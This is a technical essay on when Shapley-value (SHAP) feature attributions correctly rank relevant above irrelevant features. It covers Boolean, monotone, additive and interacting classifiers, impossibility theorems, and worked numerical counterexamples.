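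Conjunctions meet the ranking guarantee whenever each condition holds at least half the time, even if the probabilities differ. Learning that an input is 1 then at most doubles the expected output, so the earlier argument about a feature that forces the prediction on its own applies to each input at 0. Disjunctions meet the guarantee whenever each condition holds at most half the time. An alarm that sounds if any one of several rare faults occurs therefore meets it, unlike the alarm that sounds only when all three faults occur.

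A signed ranking removes the dependence on probabilities. When a conjunction predicts 0, its inputs at 0 always have negative scores and its inputs at 1 always have positive scores, so the relevant features are exactly those that push towards the prediction. The signs of the scores are therefore more useful than their sizes for explaining a conjunction.

Another difficulty is that the input probabilities are usually estimates. Cifuentes and colleagues note that people often take each feature's frequency from a dataset and treat the features as independent. To test how much errors in these frequencies matter, they trained a decision tree on housing data for districts of California, with eight features reduced to yes/no values. They estimated each frequency from samples of the data and computed the features' scores for 20 districts over the range of plausible frequencies. With samples of 12.8%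 of the data, 10 of the 20 districts still had a full feature ranking that depended on the exact frequencies. With samples of 6.4%, the top three features changed for 4 districts.

They did not compare the rankings with relevance, so these figures do not show how often a relevant and an irrelevant feature changed places. The figures do show that a guarantee for one exact distribution may not be enough in practice. Checking a range of distributions case by case is also hard. For decision trees, Cifuentes and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a feature's score is zero for some distribution in a given range. (NP-hard problems have no known algorithm that is fast in every case.) They also prove that deciding whether one feature scores at least as high as another throughout the range is similarly hard. By contrast, the fast exact algorithm mentioned earlier, from *The Tractability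 of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations over Deterministic and Decomposable Boolean Circuits* (2020), works for any single distribution with independent features.

### Monotone functions at their extreme inputs

Monotone classifiers matter more in practice than parity functions or single conjunctions. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (2021) describes monotonicity as a common requirement in practical applications. A lender, for instance, may want a guarantee that a higher income never counts against an applicant. A monotone classifier that uses more than one feature fails the strict guarantee on at least one instance, but it meets the condition on two of its instances for all input probabilities.

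One case where a guarantee can be proved is the instance where every input is 1, for which a non-constant monotone classifier always predicts 1. A feature's score at this instance is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. The proof takes three steps.

1. A set of features forces the prediction if the output is 1 whenever they are all 1. By monotonicity, it is enough to check the least favourable case, where all the other inputs are 0. So a set forces the prediction exactly when the classifier outputs 1 with those features at 1 and the rest at 0. The rule for whether a set of features forces the prediction is thus the classifier itself, with 1 standing for a feature in the set.
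2. As noted earlier, a feature is relevant exactly when adding it to some set makes the difference between forcing the prediction and not forcing it. Here, this means that the feature is relevant exactly when the classifier uses it.
3. Learning that an input is 1 never lowers the expected output, so no contribution is negative. If the classifier ignores the feature, all the contributions are zero, and so is the score. If it uses the feature, then at some point, changing the feature from 0 to 1 changes the output from 0 to 1. That point has a positive probability, so learning the feature first raises the expected output. The score averages this increase with contributions that are zero or more, so it is positive.

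The same holds at the instance where every input is 0, with the signs reversed. It also holds if some features count against class 1, as debts do, provided every feature of the instance has its most favourable value. For an applicant with everything in their favour, a score of zero means that the lender's rule ignores the feature.

The example with which Cifuentes and colleagues introduce their polynomials is of this kind, although they use it for another purpose. The classifier outputs 1 when at most one of its three inputs is 1, and the instance is (0,0,0). All three features are relevant, since holding any two at 0 forces the prediction. The third feature's score is

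r(3p + 3q − 4pq)/6,

which is positive for all probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. But the order of the features is not fixed. With p = q = 1/2, the third feature ranks first when r = 3/4, with 0.25 against about 0.19 for the others, and last when r = 1/4, with about 0.08 against 0.15. The strict condition leaves the order of the relevant features open.

Two published results come close to this one, though neither is about relevance. The 2025 paper *Explaining Risks* states part of the third step in general form. Under the property it calls individual monotonicity, a player who never lowers the worth of any coalition gets a Shapley value of at least zero. Chen (2023), in *Can I Trust the Explanations?*, concludes that the baseline Shapley value, which replaces unknown features with fixed reference values instead of averaging over them, gives good explanations of models that are monotone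 in individual features.

The nearest match comes from database research. In *The Impact of Negation on the Complexity of the Shapley Value*, Reshef, Kimelfeld and Livshits (2019) treat the facts in a database as players. Some facts are taken for granted. The value of a set of other facts is the answer to a yes/no query (1 for yes, 0 for no) when the set is added to those facts, minus the answer without it. They call a fact relevant if adding it to some set changes the answer. They show that if adding a fact can change the answer in only one direction, the fact is relevant exactly when its Shapley value is not zero. For monotone queries, Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2025), in *Shapley Revisited*, define a fact as relevant if it belongs to some minimal set that makes the answer "yes". Such a set closely resembles an abductive explanation at the all-ones instance.

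The games treat a fact outside the coalition as absent, whereas the SHAP score averages over the possible values of an unknown feature. This affects which functions are safe. Reshef and colleagues give an example in which the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two facts is present. When both are present, each fact is relevant but has a value of zero, because it changes the answer to "yes" if it comes first and back to "no" if it comes second. This is the two-input parity function at (1,1), where each feature's SHAP score is −1/4 under uniform inputs. The guarantee for parity therefore depends on averaging over unknown features.

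Away from the two extreme instances, monotone functions can fail badly. The lending rule with income, savings, a guarantor and collateral is monotone, and it misranks collateral by absolute score. A signed ranking corrects that case but not all cases. Suppose a foundation funds a project if

- the director or all three reviewers support it, and
- the treasurer or the chair signs.

Only the chair has signed, and neither the director nor any reviewer supports the project, so the foundation rejects it. Each abductive explanation consists of the director and one reviewer. The treasurer is irrelevant because the chair has signed. Under uniform inputs, the director scores about −0.405, each reviewer −0.020, and the treasurer −0.045. The treasurer therefore outranks each reviewer in absolute value. Ranking by signed score makes the same mistake, because all these scores count towards rejection.

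*Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* presents an algorithm that finds abductive and contrastive explanations of any monotone classifier, and describes it as efficient in practice. A lender with such a classifier could use the algorithm to identify relevant features directly instead of relying on Shapley scores.

### The "not all equal" function

In both parity functions and monotone functions at their extreme inputs, every feature that the classifier uses is relevant, so no irrelevant feature can have a non-zero score. This property alone does not ensure the strict guarantee, because relevant features can still score zero.

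The "not all equal" function outputs 0 when all its inputs are the same and 1 otherwise. It could flag a case on which reviewers disagree. With three inputs, the instance (0,0,1) has class 1 and two abductive explanations, {1,3} and {2,3}, because fixing any two inputs that differ forces the output to be 1, so all three features are relevant. When all the inputs are equal, only the full set forces the output, so all three are relevant there too. No instance has an irrelevant feature, so the function meets the ranking guarantee trivially.

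Yet under uniform inputs the scores at (0,0,1) are 0, 0 and 1/4. A formula proved by Morales (2025), in *SHAP Values through General Fourier Representations*, makes the reason easy to see. When features are independent, one can write a model as a sum of terms, each of which depends on a set of features and averages to zero if any of them is unknown. The SHAP score divides the value of each term equally among its features. Let sᵢ be +1 if input i is 1 and −1 if it is 0. The function is then

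3/4 − ¼ (s₁s₂ + s₁s₃ + s₂s₃).

At (0,0,1), features 1 and 2 agree, so their shared term is −1/4. Feature 3 differs from both, so the term it shares with each is +1/4. Each feature gets half of every term it shares, so features 1 and 2 each get −1/8 + 1/8 = 0, and feature 3 gets 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4. A reader would conclude that only feature 3 mattered, although it cannot force the prediction without one of the others.

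With more inputs, the result depends on whether their number is odd or even. Suppose a feature agrees with A of the other features and differs from B of them. Its score under uniform inputs is

Σ w(s) 2^(s−m) [C(B, s) − C(A, s)], for s from 1 to m − 1.

This is zero only if A and B are equal, which requires m to be odd because A and B add up to m − 1. Under uniform inputs, "not all equal" therefore meets the strict guarantee when m is even and fails it when m is odd and at least 3. For example, a flag for disagreement among reviewers meets the guarantee with four reviewers but not with three.

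### Why exact zeros are fragile

The zeros for three inputs disappear if the probabilities change a little. Let the inputs equal 1 with probabilities p, q and r. At (0,0,1),

Sv(1) = p(q + r − 1)/2 and Sv(2) = q(p + r − 1)/2.

The first is zero only if q + r = 1, and the second only if p + r = 1. If no two of the three probabilities add up to 1, the function meets the strict guarantee at all eight instances.

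Similarly, for every yes/no classifier, a feature i that the classifier uses can have a score of zero only for exceptional probabilities. By the result of Cifuentes and colleagues, the score is a polynomial in the probabilities, and a polynomial that is nonzero somewhere is zero only on a negligible set of points. So it is enough to find one set of probabilities for which the score is not zero. Let T be a smallest set of other features that can be changed from their values in the instance so that feature i makes a difference to the output. Suppose that feature i and the features in T are uncertain, and that all the others are certain to keep their present values. Feature i then affects the output only if every feature in T has changed, so it contributes only when it becomes known before all of them. These contributions all have the same sign, so the score is not zero.

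For almost all input probabilities, then, a classifier meets the strict guarantee exactly when every feature it uses is relevant at every instance. One can test this condition without computing any scores. The condition also shows that the main obstacle to the guarantee is non-zero scores for irrelevant features, which one should expect whenever the classifier uses those features at other instances. A zero score for a relevant feature is usually a coincidence of the probabilities, though uniform inputs make such coincidences more likely because they are so symmetrical.

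Most useful classifiers fail this condition because they have features that matter in some cases and not in others. The ranking guarantee allows for such features, but so far it has been proved only for conjunctions, disjunctions and, trivially, functions that use no irrelevant features.

| Class | Guarantee | Assumptions about the independent inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Parity functions and their negations | Strict | Any probabilities |
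| "Not all equal", even number of inputs | Strict | Uniform |
| "Not all equal", three inputs | Ranking; also strict if no two probabilities add up to 1 | Any probabilities |
| Classifiers whose used features are all relevant at every instance | Strict | Almost all probabilities |
| Conjunctions | Ranking | Each condition holds at least half the time |
| Disjunctions | Ranking | Each condition holds at most half the time |
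| Conjunctions and disjunctions, by signed ranking | No irrelevant feature above a relevant one | Any probabilities |
| Monotone functions, at the all-ones and all-zeros instances only | Strict condition at those instances | Any probabilities |
| Any family containing the two-input AND | Strict guarantee impossible | Any probabilities |

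## Do linear and additive models qualify?

Many of the failures so far depend on interactions, where the effect of one feature on the output depends on the values of others. An additive model has none. Its output is a constant plus one term for each feature,

f(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + … + fₘ(xₘ).

In a linear model, each term is a weight times the feature's value. An additive model becomes a classifier when we choose a threshold and predict class 1 if the sum of the terms reaches it. Many people prefer these models because they can plot each term as a curve and see the feature's effect, so these models are the strongest practical candidates for a family whose Shapley-value explanations provably never mislead.

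Suppose the features are independent. In the worth of a set S, each known feature then supplies its present term, and each unknown feature supplies the average of its term. Learning feature i replaces its average with its present term and changes nothing else. Feature i therefore contributes the same amount to every set, and its SHAP score is that amount:

Sv(i) = fᵢ(aᵢ) − E[fᵢ(xᵢ)].

For a linear model, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the feature's value and its mean. The feature contributes the same amount whichever other features are already included, so its contributions cannot cancel when they are averaged.

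### Interventional and observational scores

When features depend on one another, the two ways of averaging over the unknown ones give different scores. The observational value function is the conditional expectation that defines the SHAP score. The interventional value function keeps the known features at their present values and draws the rest from their usual joint distribution, regardless of those values:

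v(S) = E[ f(a_S, x_rest) ].

In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) prove that SHAP scores each feature of an additive model by that feature's own term, shifted to average zero, if the value function is interventional, or if it is observational and the features are independent. The interventional result holds however strongly the features depend on one another. As a check, they trained an additive model on travel data and used the SHAP tool to explain the model. For the feature they plotted, the tool's approximate scores lay almost exactly on the model's curve.

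The observational case does need independence. Bordt and von Luxburg take f = x₁ + x₂, where both features are normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. Feature 1's observational score is (1 + ρ/2)x₁ − (ρ/2)x₂, which depends on the other feature's value. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a starker case, in which the model outputs x₁ and a second yes/no feature always equals the first. If each value is equally likely, the second feature's observational score at (1,1) is 1/4, although the model never uses that feature. Its interventional score is zero.

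Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index got observational credit even though the model did not use it. They argue that this is sometimes desirable. When they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the observational ranking found more of the true genes. The interventional ranking worked much better for loan applicants. Setting its top-ranked features to their averages lowered a logistic regression's predicted odds of default far more than doing the same with the observational ranking.

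Relevance is about what the model does, so interventional scores suit it better. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) raises the usual objection to these scores, that they evaluate the model on unrealistic combinations of inputs. This matters little for an additive model, because its scores depend only on the average of each term taken separately.

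### What interactions do to recovery

When features interact, one number per feature is too few to describe the model. SHAP splits interaction terms equally, so different models can get the same scores. *Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) compares x₁ + x₂ + x₃ with x₁ + 2x₂x₃. If the features are independent with mean zero, every feature scores 1 at (1,1,1) in both models, but raising x₂ slightly from there changes the second model's output twice as much as the first's.

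An interaction index of order n scores every group of up to n features, including single features. Bordt and von Luxburg introduce one such index and show that, under the same conditions as before, it and two earlier indices recover any model whose interactions involve at most n features. For the AND of two inputs at (0,1), the order-2 scores are −1/4 for feature 1, +1/4 for feature 2 and −1/4 for the pair. Splitting the pair's score equally between the two features gives their SHAP scores of −3/8 and +1/8.

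The irrelevant feature 2 now scores as much in absolute value as feature 1, so a finer explanation is not necessarily less misleading. The complete list of scores still contains the right answer. The worth of a set is the average output plus the scores of all groups inside the set. For {1} this is 1/4 − 1/4 = 0, which equals the prediction, and with two classes and independent inputs that happens only if the set forces the prediction. For {2} it is 1/2, so {2} does not force the prediction. One could find every abductive explanation this way, but a model with m features can have 2ᵐ scores, and testing the sets directly would be simpler. High-order scores are also hard to estimate. In an experiment by Bordt and von Luxburg with up to a million samples, the estimates were precise for three-way interactions but not for seven-way ones.

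Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, extend the theory to observational scores with dependent features. They distinguish synergy, where features together have an effect that neither has alone, from redundancy, where features carry overlapping information. In the example with correlated x₁ and x₂, the model has no synergy, but the observational decomposition still contains an interaction term, −ρ(x₁ + x₂), which corrects for counting the shared information twice. They prove that SHAP fully describes a class of models only if the decomposition has no interaction terms, whether from synergy or redundancy. Some additive models fail this condition whenever features are correlated.

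### An irrelevant feature with the largest score

A score can describe an additive function perfectly and still mislead someone about the decision. Take three independent yes/no features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and let the class be 1 when

3x₁ + 3x₂ − 4x₃ ≥ 1.

At (1,1,1) the total is 2, so the class is 1.

| Feature | Present term | Average term | SHAP score | Lowest possible term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
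| 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | −4 | −2 | −2 | −4 |

If features 1 and 2 are both fixed at 1, the total is always at least 2. If only one of them is fixed, the total can fall below 1, whether or not feature 3 is also fixed. The only abductive explanation is therefore {1,2}, so feature 3 is irrelevant. But feature 3 has the largest absolute score, so the ranking guarantee fails. Ranking by signed score correctly puts feature 3 last.

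Explaining the class label instead of the total fixes this example, giving scores of 1/3, 1/3 and −1/6, but it does not work for all linear classifiers. Suppose a committee's chair has three votes, four members have one vote each, and a motion needs four votes to pass. The chair votes against and all four members vote for, so the motion passes. The chair's vote is irrelevant because fixing it at "no" never helps guarantee that the motion passes. But if each person is equally likely to vote either way, the SHAP scores for the label are −0.3 for the chair and +0.2 for each member. The irrelevant vote has the largest score in magnitude, so the label of a linear classifier lacks the ranking guarantee even with uniform inputs.

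Additive models do better when relevance is defined by the total itself. Keeping the total unchanged requires fixing every feature whose term can vary, so all of these features are relevant at every input. Such a feature has a Shapley value of zero only where its term equals that term's average, which never happens for a yes/no feature that can take both values with different terms. Additive models of independent yes/no features therefore meet the strict guarantee for their numerical output, whatever the probabilities. This result is weak in practice because the zeros only show which features the model uses.

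It also depends on allowing no change in the total. Suppose instead that changes of up to 4 do not matter in the first example. Holding feature 1 alone is then enough, because the total can only fall by 3 or rise by 4. Holding feature 2 alone is enough for the same reason. Once again, feature 3 is irrelevant but has the largest absolute score.

### A guarantee for signed rankings

In both examples, the irrelevant feature with the large score pushes against the prediction. This suggests that ranking features by their signed scores might be safe for additive classifiers, and it is safe when the inputs are uniformly distributed yes/no values. This result does not appear to be published, so the proof is given here.

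Suppose the prediction is 1; the same argument works for 0 with the directions reversed. A feature's possible loss is its present term minus the lowest value that term can take, and the margin is the amount by which the total exceeds the threshold. If any combination of feature values can occur, a set of features forces the prediction exactly when the possible losses of all features outside the set add up to no more than the margin.

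1. Suppose that feature i is relevant, feature j is irrelevant, and j's possible loss is at least as large as i's. Take an abductive explanation X that contains i. It does not contain j.
2. Replace i with j in X. The losses outside the set do not grow, so the new set still forces the prediction.
3. The new set contains an abductive explanation, and because j is irrelevant, that explanation does not include j. So the new set still forces the prediction without j.
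4. But the new set without j is just X without i. X was therefore not minimal, which is a contradiction. Every relevant feature must have a larger possible loss than every irrelevant one.
5. With uniform yes/no inputs, a feature at its more favourable value scores exactly half its possible loss. A feature at its less favourable value has no possible loss and scores zero or less. The signed ranking therefore puts every relevant feature above every irrelevant one.

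The swap in step 2 is familiar from weighted voting, where a voter with more votes can replace one with fewer in any winning coalition. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) prove the same step for additive models whose terms are small neural networks in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*. Steps 1 to 4 hold for every additive classifier, whatever the input probabilities, and only step 5 needs uniform yes/no inputs.

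The guarantee also covers the class label, and any other output that never falls when the total rises. Suppose a relevant feature i and an irrelevant feature j both have their more favourable values. The difference between their Shapley values is a sum, with positive weights, of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) over the sets S that contain neither. If i is known, j takes its less favourable value half the time, which lowers the total by the difference between j's two values. If j is known, i takes its less favourable value half the time, which lowers the total by a larger amount. Knowing i therefore gives an expected output at least as high as knowing j. If j instead has its less favourable value, its Shapley value is zero or negative, while i's is never negative.

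The objection to signed rankings in *Explainability is Not a Game* therefore does not apply to additive classifiers with uniform yes/no features. In these classifiers, a feature that pushes against the prediction is always irrelevant because it has no possible loss. A signed ranking failed for the foundation's funding rule, but that rule is not a threshold on a sum.

The signed ranking does not show where the relevant features end, and finding that cutoff can be hard. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) proves that deciding whether a given feature ever affects the class of an additive classifier with discrete inputs is coNP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case. For an input where every yes/no feature has its most favourable value, a feature is irrelevant exactly when it never affects the class, so deciding relevance is just as hard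 for such inputs.

Finding one shortest abductive explanation is much easier. With uniform yes/no inputs, one can go down the signed ranking, holding features fixed until the positive scores of the rest add up to at most half the margin. In the first example the margin is 1, so the limit is 0.5. Holding feature 1 fixed leaves a positive score of 1.5, so feature 2 must be held too. No positive scores then remain, and features 1 and 2 form a shortest explanation.

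### Uneven chances and features with more than two values

The guarantee breaks when some values are much rarer than others. Suppose a lender gives 5 points for a steady income and 1 point for a professional qualification, and accepts anyone with at least 3 points. Of the applicants, 90% have a steady income and 10% have the qualification, independently. An applicant with both gets 6 points. Income alone settles the decision, and the qualification is irrelevant. The scores for the total are

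income: 5 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.5,

qualification: 1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.9.

The irrelevant feature ranks first, and ranking by signed score gives the same order because both scores are positive. For a yes/no feature at its more favourable value, the score is the amount the total would drop if the feature changed value, multiplied by the probability of the less favourable value. A steady income is so common that having one raises the total only slightly above average, even though the application would be rejected without it. By the same formula, the guarantee still holds when a feature's two values are not equally likely, provided the less favourable value has the same probability for every feature.

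Janzing and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a model adds two features and the one further from its mean gets more credit. They see nothing wrong with this, because the scores are meant to explain why the output differs from the average. That is a fair defence of the scores as a comparison with other applicants, but it doesn't help an applicant who takes the top feature to be the main reason for acceptance.

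Explaining the decision instead of the points works in the lender's case. The decision depends only on income, so income scores 0.1 and the qualification scores 0. But when feature values are not equally likely, the guarantee can also fail for the label. Suppose the class is 1 when 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ + x₄ ≥ 4. At (1,1,1,0), the only abductive explanation is {1,2}, so feature 3 is irrelevant. If x₁ is 1 in 95% of cases and the other features are uniform, explaining the label gives feature 1 a score of about 0.034 and feature 3 a higher score of about 0.043.

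Shapley values can mislead when features take more than two values, even if those values are uniformly distributed. Suppose a model predicts class 1 when 10x₁ + x₂ reaches 3, and each feature is uniform between 0 and 1. At (0.5, 1), feature 1 alone forces class 1 because it contributes 5 to the total. Yet it scores zero because 0.5 is its average, while the irrelevant feature 2 scores 0.5. In a linear credit model, income would likewise score zero for anyone with an exactly average income, however much weight the model gave it.

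Ranking features by possible loss avoids both problems. Bassan and colleagues use this order to find the shortest explanations of neural additive models, although they let the features vary only within a small region around the instance. On one credit dataset, their explanations had 3.8 features on average, compared with 12.4 for a standard method that tries to drop features in a fixed order. When they instead estimated the lowest point of each curve from 1,000 evenly spaced samples, only 31% of the explanations on that dataset forced the prediction. An additive model's plots can therefore also mislead someone who uses them to judge which features force a decision.

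### Logistic regression, naive Bayes and boosted models

Logistic regression is linear in the log odds, the logarithm of the chance of class 1 divided by the chance of class 0. SHAP recovers the model's terms when it is used to explain the log odds. The probability and the final decision are not additive. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, show that the scores for these three outputs can differ in the sign of a feature's effect and in which feature ranks as most important.

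Their formulas for two independent, normally distributed features show why. Suppose both features have weight 1, their standard deviations are 2 and 1, the constant is 1, and the classifier accepts when the log odds are at least zero. For an applicant who is average on both features, the Shapley values are both zero for the log odds but about 0.24 and 0.09 for the decision. Learning that a feature is average doesn't change the expected log odds, but it rules out extreme values that could have led to a rejection.

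When all features are independent, uniform yes/no variables, the signed guarantee covers the log odds, the probability and the decision, because the last two never fall when the log odds rise. The relevant features may still rank differently across the three outputs. But few real logistic regressions have only features of this kind.

A naive Bayes classifier is also additive in the log odds. It starts with the log odds of the classes and, for each feature, adds the logarithm of how many times more likely the observed value is in class 1 than in class 0. Its features often take one value much more often than the others. For example, a spam filter may use thousands of words that each appear in few messages. If a legitimate message passes because it lacks words typical of spam, each absence gets a Shapley score close to zero, because absence is normal. An ordinary work-related word that does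 appear can score far higher, even though it is irrelevant. Naive Bayes also assumes that features are independent within each class. Under that assumption, features that carry information about the class are usually dependent overall, so observational Shapley scores would not recover the model's terms.

Boosted models add up many small decision trees. They are additive if each tree tests only one feature, as in the basic form of the explainable boosting machine, a popular model for tabular data. Most boosted models use trees that test several features, so they include interactions between features and are not additive. Even additive boosted models usually split a numerical feature into many ranges, so the guarantee for yes/no features does not apply to them.

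People also explain the total rather than the label because its scores are easier to compute. Bassan and colleagues prove that when each feature has only a few possible values, exact SHAP scores are easy to compute for the total of any additive model. For the class label, computing them is #P-complete, among the hardest counting problems, although it is manageable when the weights are small whole numbers. So an owner can easily get the total's scores, but in the lender's example those scores mislead and the label's do not.

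### How far is a model from additive?

A model with only a few interactions might be expected to inherit the guarantee. One interaction is enough to break it, however. Take uniform yes/no features and the total

12 − 12x₁ − 12x₂ + 16x₁x₂ + x₃,

with class 1 from 3 upwards. At (1,1,1) the total is 5, and the only abductive explanation is {1,2}. Features 1 and 2 both score zero, because their own terms and their shares of the interaction cancel out. The irrelevant feature 3 scores 0.5, so it comes first in both the absolute and the signed ranking. The class is 1 exactly when x₁ equals x₂, which is the negation of a parity function. The label's scores therefore meet the strict guarantee, while the total's scores fail even the weakest one.

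When features interact, the swap argument fails because possible losses no longer add up. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that once a neural additive model has interactions, finding a shortest explanation is as hard as for neural networks in general, even if each interaction involves only a fixed number of features. One of their remedies is to assume the worst case for each interaction term separately, even if two terms would then need the same feature to have different values, so that the losses can be added again. Any set of features that passes this stricter test forces the prediction, but the test also rejects some sets that force it.

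Kumar and colleagues measure the distance from additivity directly with Shapley residuals. For a feature i, they record its contribution to every set of other features, then look for a game in which i makes the same contributions and no other feature contributes anything. Such a game exists if i contributes the same amount to every set. Otherwise they take the best least-squares fit, and the residual is what remains unexplained. They prove that the interventional residual is zero if the feature does not interact with others in the model. For the same guarantee with observational scores, the feature must also be independent of the others in the data.

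Residuals detect interactions, but they do not show which features are relevant. For the AND of two inputs under uniform probabilities, the residual has size 1/8 for both features at all four inputs, even though one feature is irrelevant at some of those inputs. In the linear classifier 3x₁ + 3x₂ − 4x₃, all the residuals for the total are zero, yet the irrelevant feature has the largest score. A small residual shows that a score describes a feature's effect on the output well, but the score may still misrepresent the feature's role in the decision.

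Bordt and von Luxburg measured the average number of features in a model's terms, giving larger terms more weight. They compared four kinds of classifier on four datasets. Additive models predicted fairly well, though on the more complex datasets a model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which classify a case by the classes of the most similar known cases, had very high degrees of interaction but tended to be less accurate than the additive models. A trained model may therefore contain some interaction that could be removed with little loss of accuracy.

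Enouen and Liu propose a simpler check, which is to train an additive model on the same data and generally trust SHAP if that model is as accurate as the original. On data about forest cover, a neural network classified 80.4% of cases correctly and an additive model 72.4%. Adding a few low-order interactions raised the additive model's accuracy to 82.2%. On photographs of 200 bird species, the gap was much wider, at 65.0% against 33.2%. The check is a sensible way to find out whether single-feature scores leave out much of what the data require. But two equally accurate models can compute different functions, so it would be safer to test whether the additive model reproduces the original's predictions, which Enouen and Liu also suggest. Even an exact match would not establish the ranking guarantee, because additive classifiers themselves can fail it.

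## How rich can a model class be before guarantees become impossible?

The counterexamples so far assume that people take a larger score to mean a more important feature. In a rich enough class of models, the scores can lack the right information however people decode them. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that for such classes, any complete and linear method can do no better than random guessing at some basic questions about a model.

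A method is complete if its scores add up to the prediction minus a baseline, such as the average output. This property is also called the efficiency axiom. The proof uses linearity only for additive models, where each feature must get the score that its own term would get as a separate model. Interventional SHAP scores have both properties. Observational scores can lack the second property when features are correlated, so the theorem does not cover them.

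It does cover Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks. This method adds up each feature's effect on the output along a straight line from a baseline input to the instance. With a single feature, the score is the output at the instance minus the output at the baseline.

### Three models with the same score

The problem appears even with one feature. Let x be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the instance be x = 0.8. The table gives the outputs of three models at a few points, and each model is linear between neighboring points.

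| x | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising model | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Flat model | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Falling model | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1 |

All three models predict 0.8 at the instance and average 0.5, so the SHAP score is +0.3 for each. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives +0.8 for each. Yet a small increase in x raises the first model's output, leaves the second's unchanged and lowers the third's.

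Bilodeau and colleagues treat the use of an explanation as a hypothesis test. Someone sees the scores and has to decide between two hypotheses about the model, for example that its output rises with x near the instance or that it falls. The test's sensitivity is its chance of answering "falling" when the output falls, and its specificity is its chance of answering "rising" when the output rises, each taken for the worst-case model in the class. A person who ignores the scores and answers "falling" with probability t has sensitivity t and specificity 1 − t, which add up to 1.

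No test based on the scores can have a sensitivity and specificity that sum to more than 1 here. The rising and falling models have the same score, so any such test returns "falling" with the same probability t for both. Its sensitivity is therefore at most t and its specificity at most 1 − t.

The general proof works in the same way. A model can have any behaviour near the instance, and its output elsewhere can be raised or lowered until the average gives the desired score. With several features, the same adjustment works for each term of an additive model, because linearity keeps the terms' scores separate and completeness determines each one. Models that behave very differently near the instance can therefore have the same scores.

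The theorem applies to three common uses of explanations:

- describing how a model behaves near an input;
- finding spurious features, meaning features that the model should not be using;
- recourse, which means advising people how to change their features to get a better outcome.

In the example, an applicant cannot tell from the score of +0.3 whether raising x would help, and an auditor cannot tell from it whether the model responds to x near this applicant at all.

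Sensitivity and specificity are defined by the worst-case models in the class, so one pair of models with the same scores is enough to make a test no better than guessing. The theorem rules out a guarantee for the class, but it doesn't give the error rate for models that people actually train. Positive scores might still go with rising outputs in most trained networks.

### How much freedom does the argument need?

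The argument requires a baseline that includes inputs outside the neighbourhood in question, and a class containing models that behave as required inside the neighbourhood while their outputs outside it can be adjusted. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), the preprint of the same work, calls such classes "moderately rich" and says that neural networks easily qualify. The falling model needs only four hidden units of the usual kind, which output zero below some threshold and rise in a straight line above it.

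A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so at x = 0.8, which is above the average of 0.5, a positive score means that the output rises with x. Adding a single squared term breaks this guarantee. The model 4.07x − 3x² − 0.53 also predicts about 0.8 at the instance and has a score of about +0.3, but its output falls with x there, with a slope of about −0.73.

A limit on how sharply the curve can bend restores the information. Suppose that the second derivative of f never exceeds B in size, and write s for the slope at the instance a. By Taylor's theorem, replacing f with a straight line of slope s causes an error of at most B(x − a)²/2 at each x. Averaging over x gives

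| score − s × (a − average of x) | ≤ (B/2) × average of (x − a)².

In the example, the right-hand side is about 0.087B, so a score of +0.3 guarantees a rising output whenever B is below about 3.4. The same holds for each term of an additive model. Anyone who uses this result needs to know B, which they cannot work out from the scores.

Smoothness without such a limit does not help, just as it did not protect the ranking of relevant features in regression models. Requiring the model to be monotone helps with only some questions. It excludes the falling model but not the rising and flat ones, so an auditor still cannot tell whether the feature has a local effect.

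Additive models of yes/no features also fall outside the richness condition. Someone who knows how common each value is can calculate from a feature's score how much changing that feature would change the total. These models are therefore safe for this question, though they can fail the ranking guarantee.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, draw the boundary by how much an explanation reveals. They start with all the models in a class that make the observed prediction, then keep only those that would also receive the observed explanation. The explanation is informative if, with positive probability over a random sample of inputs, the remaining models can label the sample in fewer ways than the starting set could. This is a weak requirement, since ruling out one pattern of labels may be enough.

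SHAP scores are not informative for decision trees of unlimited depth. The reason is easiest to see with continuous features, where the worth of every non-empty set of features is an average over inputs that share at least one exact value with the instance. A randomly drawn input almost never shares one, so its label affects the scores only through the average over all inputs. A deep tree can surround each sampled input with a tiny box, give the box any label, and offset the change in the average elsewhere, so the scores stay the same. A shallow tree has too few leaves to do this for every sample, and Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is informative for trees of small depth.

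They find a similar boundary for other methods. Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, but become informative when gradients and curvature are low. Explanations that give the nearest input with a different class become informative for Lipschitz functions. The negative results still hold when the user receives a finite number of explanations instead of one. They conjecture that useful explanations at every input require a model that is "already simple", and they prove one version of this for tabular data.

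### Can one work out the relevant features from the scores?

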